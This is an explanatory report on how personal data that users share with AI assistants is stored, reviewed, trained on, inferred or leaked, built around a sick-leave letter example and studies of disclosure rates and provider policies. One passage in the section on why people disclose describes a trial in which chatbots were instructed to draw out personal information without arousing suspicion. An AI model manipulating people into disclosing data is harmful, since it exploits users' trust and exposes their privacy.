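# Personal data shared with AI assistants: how it leaks and what limits the leakage

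## What happens to a message, and what counts as a leak

AI assistants are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask them to draft letters, summarise documents and explain medical results. Assistants usually do better when they have the relevant details, so people supply them. Many of these details are personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

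In an ordinary case, an employee pastes a letter from her clinic into an assistant and asks for a short email to her manager requesting two weeks of sick leave. The letter contains her name, home address, phone number, a diagnosis of depression, and the names of her doctor and employer. The email needs only her name and the dates, so she could have got it without sending the rest of the letter to a technology company.

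Her full name with her address is a direct identifier, a detail that points to one person by itself, and so is her phone number. The employer and the doctor are weaker clues, though together they might narrow the field to a handful of people. The diagnosis is special-category data, the kind that European law protects most strictly, along with religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A detail can be sensitive without identifying anyone, and software that searches for names and numbers misses details of that kind. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of real chatbot conversations, reports that a commercial detector flagged nothing in a user's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk.

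### From the phone to the training set

The app on the employee's phone sends the letter, along with other information, to the provider's servers, where most of the processing happens. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the device's internet address, the browser type, the time of the request and a general location, as well as the name and payment details in the account. Even if she had deleted her name from the letter, it would still have come from an account with her name on it.

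On the server, the text goes to a language model, a program that calculates what text is likely to come next. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token is about 3.5 characters of English, so a letter of 2,000 characters is about 570 tokens. The model makes its calculations using a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Each round of training adjusts the weights slightly, until the model predicts likely endings such as "right", "around" and "back". Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data, turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

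The employee's request, including the letter, is the prompt. The model receives it inside a larger block of text, the context window, which also holds the provider's instructions and the conversation so far. Each turn sends the whole window again, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains. If she answers the first draft with "make it more formal", her address and diagnosis go through the model again. Current flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens, so the letter will stay in the window throughout any normal chat.

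None of this changes the model's weights. The same model serves other users at the same time, and providers update it in separate training runs. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) say providers are reluctant to update more often because each update needs training equipment and a fresh round of safety checks, and risks making the model forget what it knew. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They trained a small open model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained each fact as a repeated statement, the finished model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier nineteen. When they used varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. Some researchers want models that adjust their weights during use, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*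 (2026) counts 87 papers on the idea. For now, providers still usually train a model first and deploy it afterwards, an arrangement that *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) aims to replace.

The provider still has the letter after the model has written the email. OpenAI keeps a conversation in the user's history until she deletes it, then removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and text that it has already separated from her account. A limited number of staff and contractors may open it to investigate abuse, give support, deal with legal matters or, unless she has opted out, improve the models. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers look at a subset of chats, which Google disconnects from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Disconnecting the account does not by itself remove a name written at the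 top of a letter.

If she used an account that her company pays for, the company's administrators can access the account's content, as OpenAI discloses. Her employer could then find the diagnosis in the chat, even though the email kept it from her manager.

The product may also save a note for later conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday, and on Thursday the product inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. The product can carry over a diagnosis in the same way. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) gives an invented chat in which a user mentions an age, an occupation and a cognitive symptom. The product saves all three to memory, but the visible reply gives no hint of this. Such notes are plain text stored outside the model, so this is assistant memory, not memorisation in the weights.

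Whether the letter is used for training depends on the account and its settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and does not train on those from business accounts by default. It also takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data before training. The letter could affect a model only if a later training run included it.

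### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people always share information in some setting, each setting has norms about where it may go, and a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, whether or not the information is secret. For example, a doctor does nothing wrong in telling an employee her diagnosis, but the employee would have every reason to complain if the doctor told her manager the same thing.

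Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). In the consulting room, the doctor is the sender, the patient is both recipient and subject, and the principle is medical confidentiality. In the email to the manager, the patient is the sender, the information should be only her dates of absence, and the principle is that an employer gets what it needs to grant leave. Pasting the letter into the assistant creates a flow that differs from both. The recipient is a company with no part in her treatment or her job, the information is the entire letter, the subjects now include the doctor, and the principle, as she understands it, is that the company will use the text to write her email. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) conclude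 in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that changing even one parameter creates a new flow, which needs its own justification.

Test cases for language models show that changing a single parameter can change whether information should be shared. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), a fellow shopper who asks for someone's home address while the two compare laptops should not get it, even if he works for a courier firm. After a sale that requires a delivery address, the address should go to the retailer's delivery team but not its marketing team. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) has a case closer to the sick-leave letter. A coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition and has Jordan's permission to share it, and only the person asking varies: a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist.

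The theory is weakest on the provider's servers, where a message spends most of its time. Doctors and patients have had centuries to settle what a doctor may repeat, but Cheon and colleagues concede that norms for conversations with an AI assistant do not exist yet. They therefore adopt their own baseline, that the provider may use a conversation to produce the answer and must justify anything further. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) points out that the theory relies heavily on the transmission principle, which is often implicit in roles and unwritten understandings. Some research on language models avoids this problem by leaving parameters out, which *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticises.

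On this account, a leak is a flow of personal data to a recipient, or for a use, that breaks the norms under which the data was given. If a stranger reads the employee's chat, that is a leak under any defensible norm. If a contractor reads it to grade the assistant's prose, that is a leak under a strict baseline but routine use under the provider's terms. People who disagree about whether the contractor's reading is a leak mostly agree on the facts but disagree about which norm should apply.

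### Six events that share a name

In everyday use "leak" covers six different events. Any of them can break a norm, and none does so automatically.

| Event | In the sick-leave case | Who learns what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The employee pastes the letter | The provider receives the full text | On sending |
| Retention | The provider stores the chat after answering | Authorised staff, contractors or account administrators can read the letter | From the answer until the last copy goes |
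| Carry-over | The assistant brings the diagnosis into another conversation or task | Whoever sees the new output learns the diagnosis | Minutes to months later |
| Exposure to outsiders | A thief, a court or a stranger with a public link gets the chat | Someone outside the service reads the transcript | At any time while a copy exists |
| Inference | Someone works out a fact that the text leaves unstated, such as her age | Whoever holds the text learns more than she wrote | Whenever they analyse it, even with the names gone |
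| Memorisation | Training stores passages of the letter in a model's weights | A person who prompts that model may recover them | After a training run that included the letter |

Disclosure comes first in her case, but the later events need not happen in sequence. A breach exposes the stored chat whether or not the provider ever trained on it. Similarly, a remedy can address some events and leave others possible. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories and OpenAI does not train on them, which addresses carry-over into later chats and memorisation. However, OpenAI may retain a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and the chat could still be exposed while that copy exists. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that engineers testing privacy have to specify where the data sits, because a defence against memorisation does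 not stop a system from fetching documents for the wrong user.

Inference and memorisation are the pair most easily confused, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats the line between them as fundamental. Memorisation requires that the letter was in the training data. Inference requires only the text and a capable reader, human or machine. (Engineers also use "inference" for the ordinary running of a trained model, which is another matter.)

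OpenAI removes duplicate text "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", a precaution that makes sense only if its models can repeat that data. It also tells the public that its models do not retain copies of their training data, which is true in the sense that weights are numbers and not files. Text can still leave a trace in a model that fails to answer questions about it. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on repeated statements of facts, which raised the likelihood it gave to those statements. For the facts on which the model failed every question after the last round of this training, a median of 69% of that increase remained.

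Researchers have studied these events very unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from a decade of leading conferences. Of these, 48.4% dealt with training data leaking out of models and 43.6% with direct leakage of chats from providers, with much of the latter group focusing on private or decentralised computing. Only 2% dealt with leaks through AI agents, the assistants that act on a user's behalf. The paper's category for direct chat leakage includes both breaches and storage under terms that users never understood. These are better kept apart, because providers store conversations as a matter of course, while a breach is an accident or a crime.

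### Accepted terms and other people's letters

Suppose the employee has read the terms, knows that a reviewer may see her chat, and pastes the letter anyway. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) stresses that, under contextual integrity, what matters is whether the flow is appropriate, and consent alone does not settle that. Consent can still be part of the transmission principle. If she understood the terms, the storage and review they describe are hard to call a leak of her own data. Her consent does not cover theft or uses that the terms never mentioned.

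The word "understood" is hard to apply. Mireshghallah and Li object that providers treat small gestures as consent, and their best example still holds. OpenAI says that if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up on a reply, the entire conversation may be used for training, which in the employee's case would include the letter. They also claim that people who cannot afford a subscription must accept training to get access. That is overstated for ChatGPT, since they themselves note that its free users can opt out.

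Suppose an employee sends her manager a clinic letter to support a request for leave, and the manager pastes it into an AI assistant to draft a sympathetic reply. Only the manager has accepted the provider's terms. The employee shared the letter so that someone could decide about her leave, and sending her diagnosis to another company is a new flow of information that she had no say in. The leak happens when the manager sends the letter, even if no reviewer or thief ever opens the chat. If the employee had instead asked a friend to put the letter through an assistant to explain the medical terms, the same disclosure would have served her purpose and had her agreement.

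People discuss others with AI assistants often enough that providers plan for it. Google tells European users that it processes personal data about other people when a request calls for it, such as summarising an email from a named contact. Mireshghallah and colleagues reproduce a chat, with details altered, in which a professor's draft recommendation includes a student's mark. The chat comes from WildChat, a public dataset whose makers gave free use of a chatbot to people who agreed to share their conversations. The person who typed in the letter agreed to this, and the student's mark went into the dataset with the rest of the chat. The original sick-leave letter also includes a third party, the doctor, although someone who signs a letter expects other people to read the signature.

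## What people tell assistants

Outside researchers cannot read the chats on a provider's servers, so they count what people disclose in chats they get from other sources. Each source covers a different group of people.

The earliest large count used WildChat, a public dataset of volunteered chats. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran 5,000 of its English conversations, at most one per internet address, through a commercial detector for names, contact details, account numbers and similar items. The detector flagged over 70% of them, even though WildChat's makers had already used a tool to remove personal data. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such detectors do not cover, like drug use or sexual preferences.

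Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in *Chatbot Confessions*. Users had created sharing links for these chats, and search engines and web archives had picked up the links. A language model found private data in 8,131 of them, or 8.1% of the conversations.

Researchers paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories up to February 2026. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1,242,109 messages from these histories. They then tested what a model could still infer from what remained after filtering. Zaman and Hoque's study of ChatGPT's memory, which evidently uses the same donors, found health information in 21.3% of 179,057 conversations and rated 3.62% of all the conversations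 as a high or extreme privacy risk.

| Study | Chats | Unit | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | English WildChat logs | Conversation | Names, organisations, contact details and numbers that a detector flags, fictional names included | Over 70% |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Chats shared by public link | Conversation | 44 kinds of private detail, from home addresses to passwords | 8.1% |
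| Zaman and Garimella | Donated histories | Message | Twenty categories, including habits and mood | 34.5% |
| Zaman and Hoque | Donated histories | Conversation | Health information, including age or occupation given as context | 21.3% |

### Why the rates differ

If a user mentions her diagnosis in one message of a six-message conversation, 17% of her messages contain personal information but 100% of her conversations do. The donors wrote about six messages per conversation, so counting Zaman and Garimella's data by conversation instead of by message would probably give a figure above 34.5%. That would widen the gap between the donated histories and the shared links, so the difference in units would not explain it.

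Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how they define personal data. Mollaeefar and colleagues looked for details such as addresses, names, account numbers, passwords and diagnoses. They left out religion, ethnicity, political opinion and sexual orientation, reasoning that people mostly reveal these indirectly and that judging such cases is subjective. They also excluded public figures and well-known places. Zaman and Garimella used a much broader definition. Their model classified a user's remark about not feeling well off as wealth, and another's mention of blocking trackers in Firefox as lifestyle. Job and education, lifestyle and habits, and mood together make up 55% of the messages it flagged, while personal identifiers make up 2%. They also instructed the model to treat whatever a user asks about as concerning that user, unless the user clearly says otherwise.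 The 34.5% is therefore best read as the share of messages that touch on the user's life, far fewer of which would help a stranger find that person.

It is also unclear which messages the model classified. Zaman and Garimella describe sorting only messages that an earlier filter had flagged for statements about traits such as age, gender and religion, but in another passage they describe evaluating all 1.24 million.

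The WildChat figure, by contrast, is high because the detector cannot distinguish real people's names from characters' names, and people often used WildChat to write stories. The detector also wrongly labeled pieces of code as web addresses. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have chosen WildChat specifically for things they did not want to type into their own accounts.

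For shared links, selection instead lowers the rate, because people chose those chats as fit for someone else to see. Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore call their 8% a lower bound. Their counts give rates of 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot, but ChatGPT supplied 87% of the conversations, so the overall figure largely reflects ChatGPT. Donors handed over whole histories, so they could not pick their most presentable chats, but they were online workers, younger and more at ease with technology than most people in their countries.

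Finally, the models that count disclosures make mistakes. Mollaeefar and colleagues had three privacy experts read 200 conversations. By majority vote, the experts found disclosures in 100 of them, and the model had missed 31 of those. It tended to miss job titles and employers, and to flag city names that the experts considered harmless. Of the 117 conversations in which the model had found no disclosure, more than a quarter contained one. If that share held across the whole dataset, the true rate would be nearer 30% than 8%. A check of 200 conversations, chosen to include both flagged and unflagged ones, cannot establish that, but it does show that the 8% figure is uncertain.

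### What the health figure counts

Zaman and Hoque found health disclosures in 21.3% of conversations, but most of these disclosures were not about illness. The largest category, at about 40%, was age, gender or occupation given as context for a health or fitness question. Diet, exercise, sleep and supplements made up another quarter. Symptoms accounted for 16%, the names of hospitals or doctors for 8.6%, and stigmatised conditions such as mental illness or sexually transmitted infections for 8.1%. Patient numbers and other direct clinical identifiers appeared in 632 conversations.

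The other study of these donors shows how much the definition matters. Zaman and Garimella's categories for physical and mental health cover 5.3% of the messages they flagged, or about 23,000 messages. Even if each came from a different conversation, they would account for only about 11% of the donated conversations, roughly half the rate that Zaman and Hoque report. Both studies used the same language model, and the main difference was in its instructions. Zaman and Garimella's model had to pick the one closest label for each message, so a user's age went under age and a running habit under lifestyle.

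The conversations in the 3.62% are closer to what most people would worry about. Zaman and Hoque rated a conversation as high risk if it named a hospital, clinic or doctor, and as extreme risk if it contained a patient number or a stigmatised condition. The sick-leave letter would meet both tests because it names a doctor and includes a diagnosis of depression. Brazilian donors had the highest share of such conversations, at 5.5%, compared with 3.2% to 3.4% in the other three countries.

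These figures do not add up exactly, but the discrepancies do not change the overall findings. The low, moderate and high-to-extreme tiers sum to 37,828 conversations, 337 fewer than the 38,165 reported to contain health information. The conversations with and without health information add up to 337 more than the total, so the model probably gave those 337 both a health category and a no-risk score. The 6,532 conversations in the top two tiers are 3.65% of the total, slightly more than the printed 3.62%.

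A larger uncertainty is whether the health details are about the user or someone else. The model's instructions were to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise. Two of the researchers checked 200 cases and agreed with the model on 188, but they were checking whether its labels followed the instructions, so the result doesn't show how often that assumption was right.

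### Early in the history, late in the conversation

Two findings about when people disclose personal information seem to conflict. In the longer shared conversations, 60% of disclosures fall in the last quarter of the conversation, but the median donor first discloses something personal within the first 14% of their history.

The two studies measure different things. Zaman and Garimella looked for the first disclosure in everything a person had ever typed into ChatGPT. The median donor in Zaman and Hoque's data had written 427 messages. In a history of that length, the 14% point is about the sixtieth message, which at six messages per conversation falls in roughly the tenth conversation. The first disclosure could come at the end of that conversation. Mollaeefar and colleagues looked at all the disclosures within a single conversation, so both findings can be true of the same person.

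Zaman and Garimella also report that, on average, the first half of a donor's history contains 52.2% of the flagged messages. People start disclosing personal data early and continue at much the same rate, so a warning shown only when someone opens an account would come long before most of their disclosures.

The 60% figure comes from a small part of the shared-link data. Only 2,036 conversations were long enough for the software to split, and 407 of those contained private data, with 1,182 disclosures in total. Across these conversations, the first three quarters held 12.6%, 12.1% and 15.3% of the disclosures, and the last quarter held the remaining 60%. The share is nearly flat and then jumps, whereas it would rise gradually if users steadily became less guarded. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may grow comfortable as a conversation goes on, but acknowledge that the task could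 equally explain the pattern. Someone drafting a complaint, for example, may settle the argument first and add the address and account number when the text is nearly finished.

### Which details the task needs

Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the WildChat conversations by task, such as translation, editing or personal advice, so their data also show what people were using the assistant for when they disclosed something.

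The detector flagged personal details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit or debug code. Both rates are below the figure for the whole sample, but neither task seems to need personal data. Names, phone numbers and passport numbers usually stay the same in translation, so someone who needs a clinic letter in another language could replace them with placeholders and lose little, except occasionally when grammar depends on whether a person is male or female. Code often contains details that the user never thinks about and that are rarely needed to fix it. One programmer pasted a file whose opening comment gave a full name and work email address. Others pasted the secret tokens that control an online service, which the detector mislabelled as bank account numbers.

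Private information is harder to remove from drafting requests, because the assistant needs some of it to write the message. WildChat users pasted private emails and texts word for word, many of them about work or money. In one, with the names altered, the user reports that a business contact has accepted 1.75 instead of 2.00 and that people in Amsterdam know. To polish that message, an assistant needs the fact that somebody accepted a lower figure, but not the contact's real name. A job application needs the applicant's work history, but she can add her address and phone number after the assistant has finished.

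Users have the least control over what they share when they ask for a summary, because they usually share the whole document. While checking conversations by hand, Mollaeefar and colleagues found that some users had uploaded CVs and medical prescriptions. Their software read only typed text, so the 8.1% excludes the contents of such files. An assistant needs the drug, the dose and perhaps the patient's age to explain a prescription, but the file also contains the names of the patient and the prescriber.

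Health questions are the most difficult case because the assistant may need the most sensitive details. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. This figure covers one product and includes people who want a healthier routine, and a person can ask about a disease without revealing anything about themselves. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 47% said they discussed health and wellness with it.

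A good answer to a medical question may depend on age, sex, symptoms, medication and test results, but seldom on a name, a patient number or the clinic's address. Some details can be both useful and identifying. Zaman and Hoque give an example, with the specifics replaced, of a 28-year-old woman in Mumbai who has tested positive for dengue fever. Her age and city could both be medically relevant, since dengue is more common in some places than others, but they also narrow down who she is. Removing everything that might help to identify her would make the advice worse.

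Since July 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to link their medical records and the data in Apple's Health app, so that the assistant can compare a new lab result with earlier ones. Users don't have to type or upload the same details repeatedly, but the assistant may use facts from a record they have not reread. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before using the connected data, though users can choose to always allow it.

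### Details about other people

None of the four studies reports how often users disclose information about third parties. Two of them instruct the model to attribute details to the user by default, so a question about a mother's biopsy results can be counted as the daughter's health information. Mollaeefar and colleagues count 1,492 disclosures of names, which include both users' own names and those of people they mention.

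There is little doubt that people often tell assistants about others. One WildChat user describes their girlfriend's video with another boy and asks who is in the wrong. Another feels lonely because of their parents' divorce. A donor in Zaman and Garimella's study writes about a baby's needs and what a spouse wants. Family life and relationships make up 4% of the messages flagged in that study. It is hard to write about these subjects without describing someone else, and the same is true of much personal advice and work correspondence.

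Replacing a name with "my girlfriend" protects her from strangers, but it does much less if the chat reaches someone who knows the couple or if the user's account is in his own name.

### Why people disclose

The simplest explanation for why people share personal data with assistants is that it helps with their task, and surveys support this. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues asked 211 British users what they would share with an assistant if it were relevant to their task. Only 21% were not at all willing to share their medical history, compared with 66% for contact details and 93% for bank details. Users may therefore guard a phone number more closely than a diagnosis, although European law protects the diagnosis more strictly. But someone who would never type her phone number into a chat still sends it when she pastes a letter that contains it. Only 27%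 of the surveyed users said they had removed sensitive information from a prompt.

Tran and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents also doubted that their ChatGPT conversations would stay private, yet nearly half discussed health and 35% their finances. They were much less willing to hand over data in bulk, and on average refused to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, whether for more personalized answers or for a subscription worth $200. People seem more willing to disclose information when a particular answer depends on it than when the benefit is vague.

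Many users also misunderstand what happens to the information afterwards. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 36% wrongly thought that opting out of training would remove what a model had already learned from their chats, and almost half wrongly expected that deleting their chat history would remove it from the model within days. While 91% thought it possible that a developer's employees could read a user's chats, only 40% had considered this before the survey. Only 29% knew that they could opt out of training, and 7% had done so.

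It is less clear that these mistakes cause the disclosures. Neither survey compared what people believed with what they had typed. Tran's respondents disclosed personal information despite doubting that their chats were private, so a false sense of security cannot fully explain why people disclose. Better information might still change what some people send, especially those who expect to be able to retract it later.

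The assistant's manner may also affect how much people disclose. Mollaeefar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people disclosed more to chatbots with human-like cues. They also cite interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, and who got a false sense of trust from the chatbots' fluent language and follow-up questions. Mireshghallah and colleagues point to research suggesting that people open up to chatbots because they feel anonymous and expect no judgment.

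The strongest experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial, described by Mollaeefar and colleagues, in which 502 people talked to chatbots, some of which had instructions to draw out personal information. Some of the tactics worked without making the participants uncomfortable or suspicious. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, but it does ask follow-up questions, and in a conversation about symptoms, answering a sensible follow-up question often means revealing another personal detail.

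## What providers keep, who reads it, and when it is used for training

Once the employee has pasted her clinic letter into an assistant, the provider decides how long to store it, whether staff or contractors may read it, whether to train models on it, and whether to use it to choose advertisements. Settings menus tend to put these choices side by side. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI added a Privacy Center to ChatGPT that links to the settings for memory, data use, connected apps and account security. A user who turns off one setting there may believe she has turned off the others.

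### What each setting changes

ChatGPT's training setting is called "Improve the model for everyone", according to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), a consumer guide last checked on 6 December 2026. If the employee switches it off, OpenAI still stores the letter, and authorised people can open it for reasons other than training.

Suppose instead that she leaves training on and deletes the chat a year later. OpenAI deletes the transcript within the usual 30 days, unless an exception such as a court order applies. But if OpenAI trained a model on the chat during that year, deleting the chat does not change the model's weights.

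Reading and training are also separate. Software can use a chat for training without anyone looking at it, and a contractor can read a chat to check for fraud without adding it to any training data. Software can also choose advertisements without a human reader or a change to the model, by working out a person's interests from a stored conversation. A promise not to train on the letter therefore doesn't rule out the diagnosis affecting which advertisements she sees.

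Users can easily mistake one protection for another, as two recent ChatGPT features show. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe locked chats, introduced on 20 October, which are hidden from the ordinary history and from search and open with a four-digit PIN or the device's security check. A lock would keep the letter from someone who picks up the employee's phone, but it doesn't change her retention or training settings. Since 27 August, users have also been able to save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular chat under the account's usual training and memory settings. If the employee saves a temporary chat to keep the email, she also saves the letter.

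A provider can also delete an original but keep something derived from it. OpenAI's meeting assistant, for example, deletes the audio once its notes are ready but saves the notes. ChatGPT's virtual try-on tool for clothes keeps the user's photo for next time, until the user changes or deletes it.

The table shows how OpenAI's settings worked in early December 2026. For company and university accounts, OpenAI (2026) refers users to their organisation's retention policies.

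| What the employee does | Is the chat still stored? | Can people still read it? | Can OpenAI train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the default settings | Yes, until she deletes it | Yes, for abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement | Yes |
| Turns off model improvement | Yes, until she deletes it | Yes, except for model improvement | No, unless she rates a reply |
| Deletes the chat | For up to 30 days, or longer under the exceptions | Yes, while a copy exists | Any earlier training stands |
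| Uses a temporary chat | For up to 30 days | Yes, for safety purposes | No, unless she saves it |
| Locks the chat | Yes | OpenAI has announced no change | Depends on her training setting, as before |
| Uses her company's account | Depends on the company's policy | Yes, and the company's administrators can too | Not by default |

### What the policies of six developers allowed

OpenAI trains on personal chats by default, which is a common practice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined six US companies' May 2025 policies for their consumer chatbots: Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

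The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to other documents that covered the chatbot. Some of these were too general, so the researchers also opened new accounts and collected the policies that appeared during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. OpenAI alone relied on at least six documents. The researchers then sorted the contents by hand. They based most of the categories on California's consumer privacy law, took some from European law, and created others for the use of chats in training.

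All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but the others did not. Some kept chats indefinitely. Developers could train on sensitive information, including health and biometric data, and on uploaded files, so attaching the clinic letter would not have protected it any better than pasting it. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. Google and Meta also disclosed that they might use customers' data from their other services to train models or personalise the chatbot.

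These findings describe what the companies' policies allowed. A policy can permit training on a chat that the company later filters out or never uses, and outsiders cannot check which chats went into a model. King and colleagues are right to say "appear", because the policies often left out essential information. The study is therefore strong evidence of what users permitted in 2025, but only weak evidence of how many of their chats were used for training.

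The default matters because few people change it, as the British survey by Malki and colleagues found. If a company required users to opt in, most chats would stay out of its training data for the same reason.

King and colleagues also object that this default fits poorly with two principles of data protection. Data minimisation means collecting only what a specific purpose requires, and purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose for which the company collected it. The employee sent her letter to get an email written, and training a future model is a separate purpose. The company has a commercial reason to train on the letter, because developers have already scraped much of the English-language web and want new text.

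Three of the six companies still had the same basic arrangement more than a year later. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported on 21 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google store conversations for varying periods and train on them, and that users can delete past chats or change some settings. All three may keep flagged chats longer for legal purposes. The findings about Amazon, Meta and Microsoft date from May 2025, and companies can change such terms within months, so users of those products may want to check the current settings.

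Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, told ABC News that outsiders still cannot see what companies remove from chats before training. She advised people to redact medical files before uploading them, opt out of training where possible and use temporary chats, though she said only that companies "may use less of" these chats for training.

### Human review

Companies have people review chats that look suspicious because software is poor at judging intent. A program might flag a conversation about forging a doctor's note, but it may take a person to tell whether the user is planning fraud or writing a novel. Companies also have people grade answers to help improve later models, and a chat can be chosen for grading even if nothing in it looks suspicious.

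In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class-action lawsuit, asking to represent everyone in the same position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they claim that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

Part of this is undisputed. OpenAI's policy discloses that contractors may open chats, and its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) lists outside vendors for customer service and for "support and safety monitoring and improvement services". The company says these vendors handle personal data only on its instructions and to do their jobs. The vendor clause also covers hosting companies, which may store a chat without anyone there reading it, so it doesn't show that people at every vendor read chats. The notice also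 gives no number that would support or contradict the figure of millions.

OpenAI's published position is that it tells users about outside access and lets them opt out of having their chats used to improve its models. It is harder to say whether this amounts to consent, since most users in the British survey had not thought about employees reading chats until the researchers asked. Even if the terms were accurate, a user who never considered that a contractor might read her letter has agreed to it only in a weak sense.

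### Why providers keep conversations

Providers say they keep chats mainly to detect abuse, let users continue earlier conversations, and improve their models. Abuse detection is the hardest of these to give up. A person planning a fraud may ask for one harmless-looking piece at a time, and the provider can see the pattern only by comparing messages from different days. Providers may also need to review a chat after someone reports harm. Some monitoring of agents, which carry out tasks for users, happens while they work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added checks for cases where an agent might have misread its instructions, and it can pause the conversation for the user to review.

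This is a good argument for keeping chats for a while, but not obviously for years. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, then deletes them. If a month is enough for those, the safety case for keeping ordinary, unflagged chats much longer is weak. A longer period is easier to defend for chats that have already been flagged as suspicious.

Continuity mainly benefits the user. A patient may want to return to an explanation of her blood test when the next result arrives, which she can't do if the provider has deleted the conversation. This justifies keeping the chat only for as long as she wants it, and doesn't justify showing it to a contractor or training on it.

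The argument that training on conversations makes models better is harder to assess. Real conversations contain the vague, incomplete questions that people ask, and they show where an assistant fails. In medicine, training on them could help an assistant recognize sooner that someone needs urgent care. But models can also improve in other ways. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes two years of work with more than 260 physicians, who had given feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times. By July, every version of GPT-5.6 outperformed GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test of difficult health tasks, and the company had by then promised not to train on conversations in its health feature.

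The improvement shows only that progress was possible without one especially sensitive set of conversations. It doesn't show that OpenAI can do without users' health conversations, because most people were asking about their health in ordinary chats, which the company could train on unless they had opted out. A provider that wants to add such a sensitive set to its training data would make a better case by showing how much it helps.

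### Zero data retention

Some business customers can avoid almost all storage of their text through zero data retention, under which the provider answers a request without keeping the text afterwards. It is for organisations that connect their own software to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

Suppose the employee's company builds a tool for writing leave requests and has a zero data retention agreement with the provider. The letter still goes to the provider's servers, and the model processes her diagnosis. But once the email is finished, there should be no transcript on those servers for a contractor to read, a thief to steal or an engineer to add to a training set. The company may still keep its own copy, so the agreement does little for an employee who mainly wants to hide the diagnosis from her employer.

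OpenAI does not turn on zero data retention for every API customer. A 10 November entry in its Filipino release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), refers to organisations whose zero data retention is approved and active. Requiring approval makes sense for the provider, which can't look back at what a customer's users did if it keeps no data.

According to the same entry, eligible API customers can have the GPT-6 Luna model process their requests entirely within India, Japan or Australia. Where a provider processes data is separate from how long it keeps it. A provider could process a letter entirely in Japan and still keep it for ten years.

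Zero data retention goes further than the usual protection for business accounts, which covers only the use of data for training. A manager who hears that "our data isn't used for training" still doesn't know who stores the chats or who can see them.

### How the promises about health data changed

OpenAI's privacy promises for its health feature changed considerably within a year. ChatGPT Health, announced on 7 January 2026, was originally a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. Chats, files and memories from Health stayed there, although the assistant could bring in context from a user's other chats. OpenAI said it would not train its models on Health conversations. If someone asked a health question elsewhere in ChatGPT, ChatGPT would suggest moving to Health "for these additional protections".

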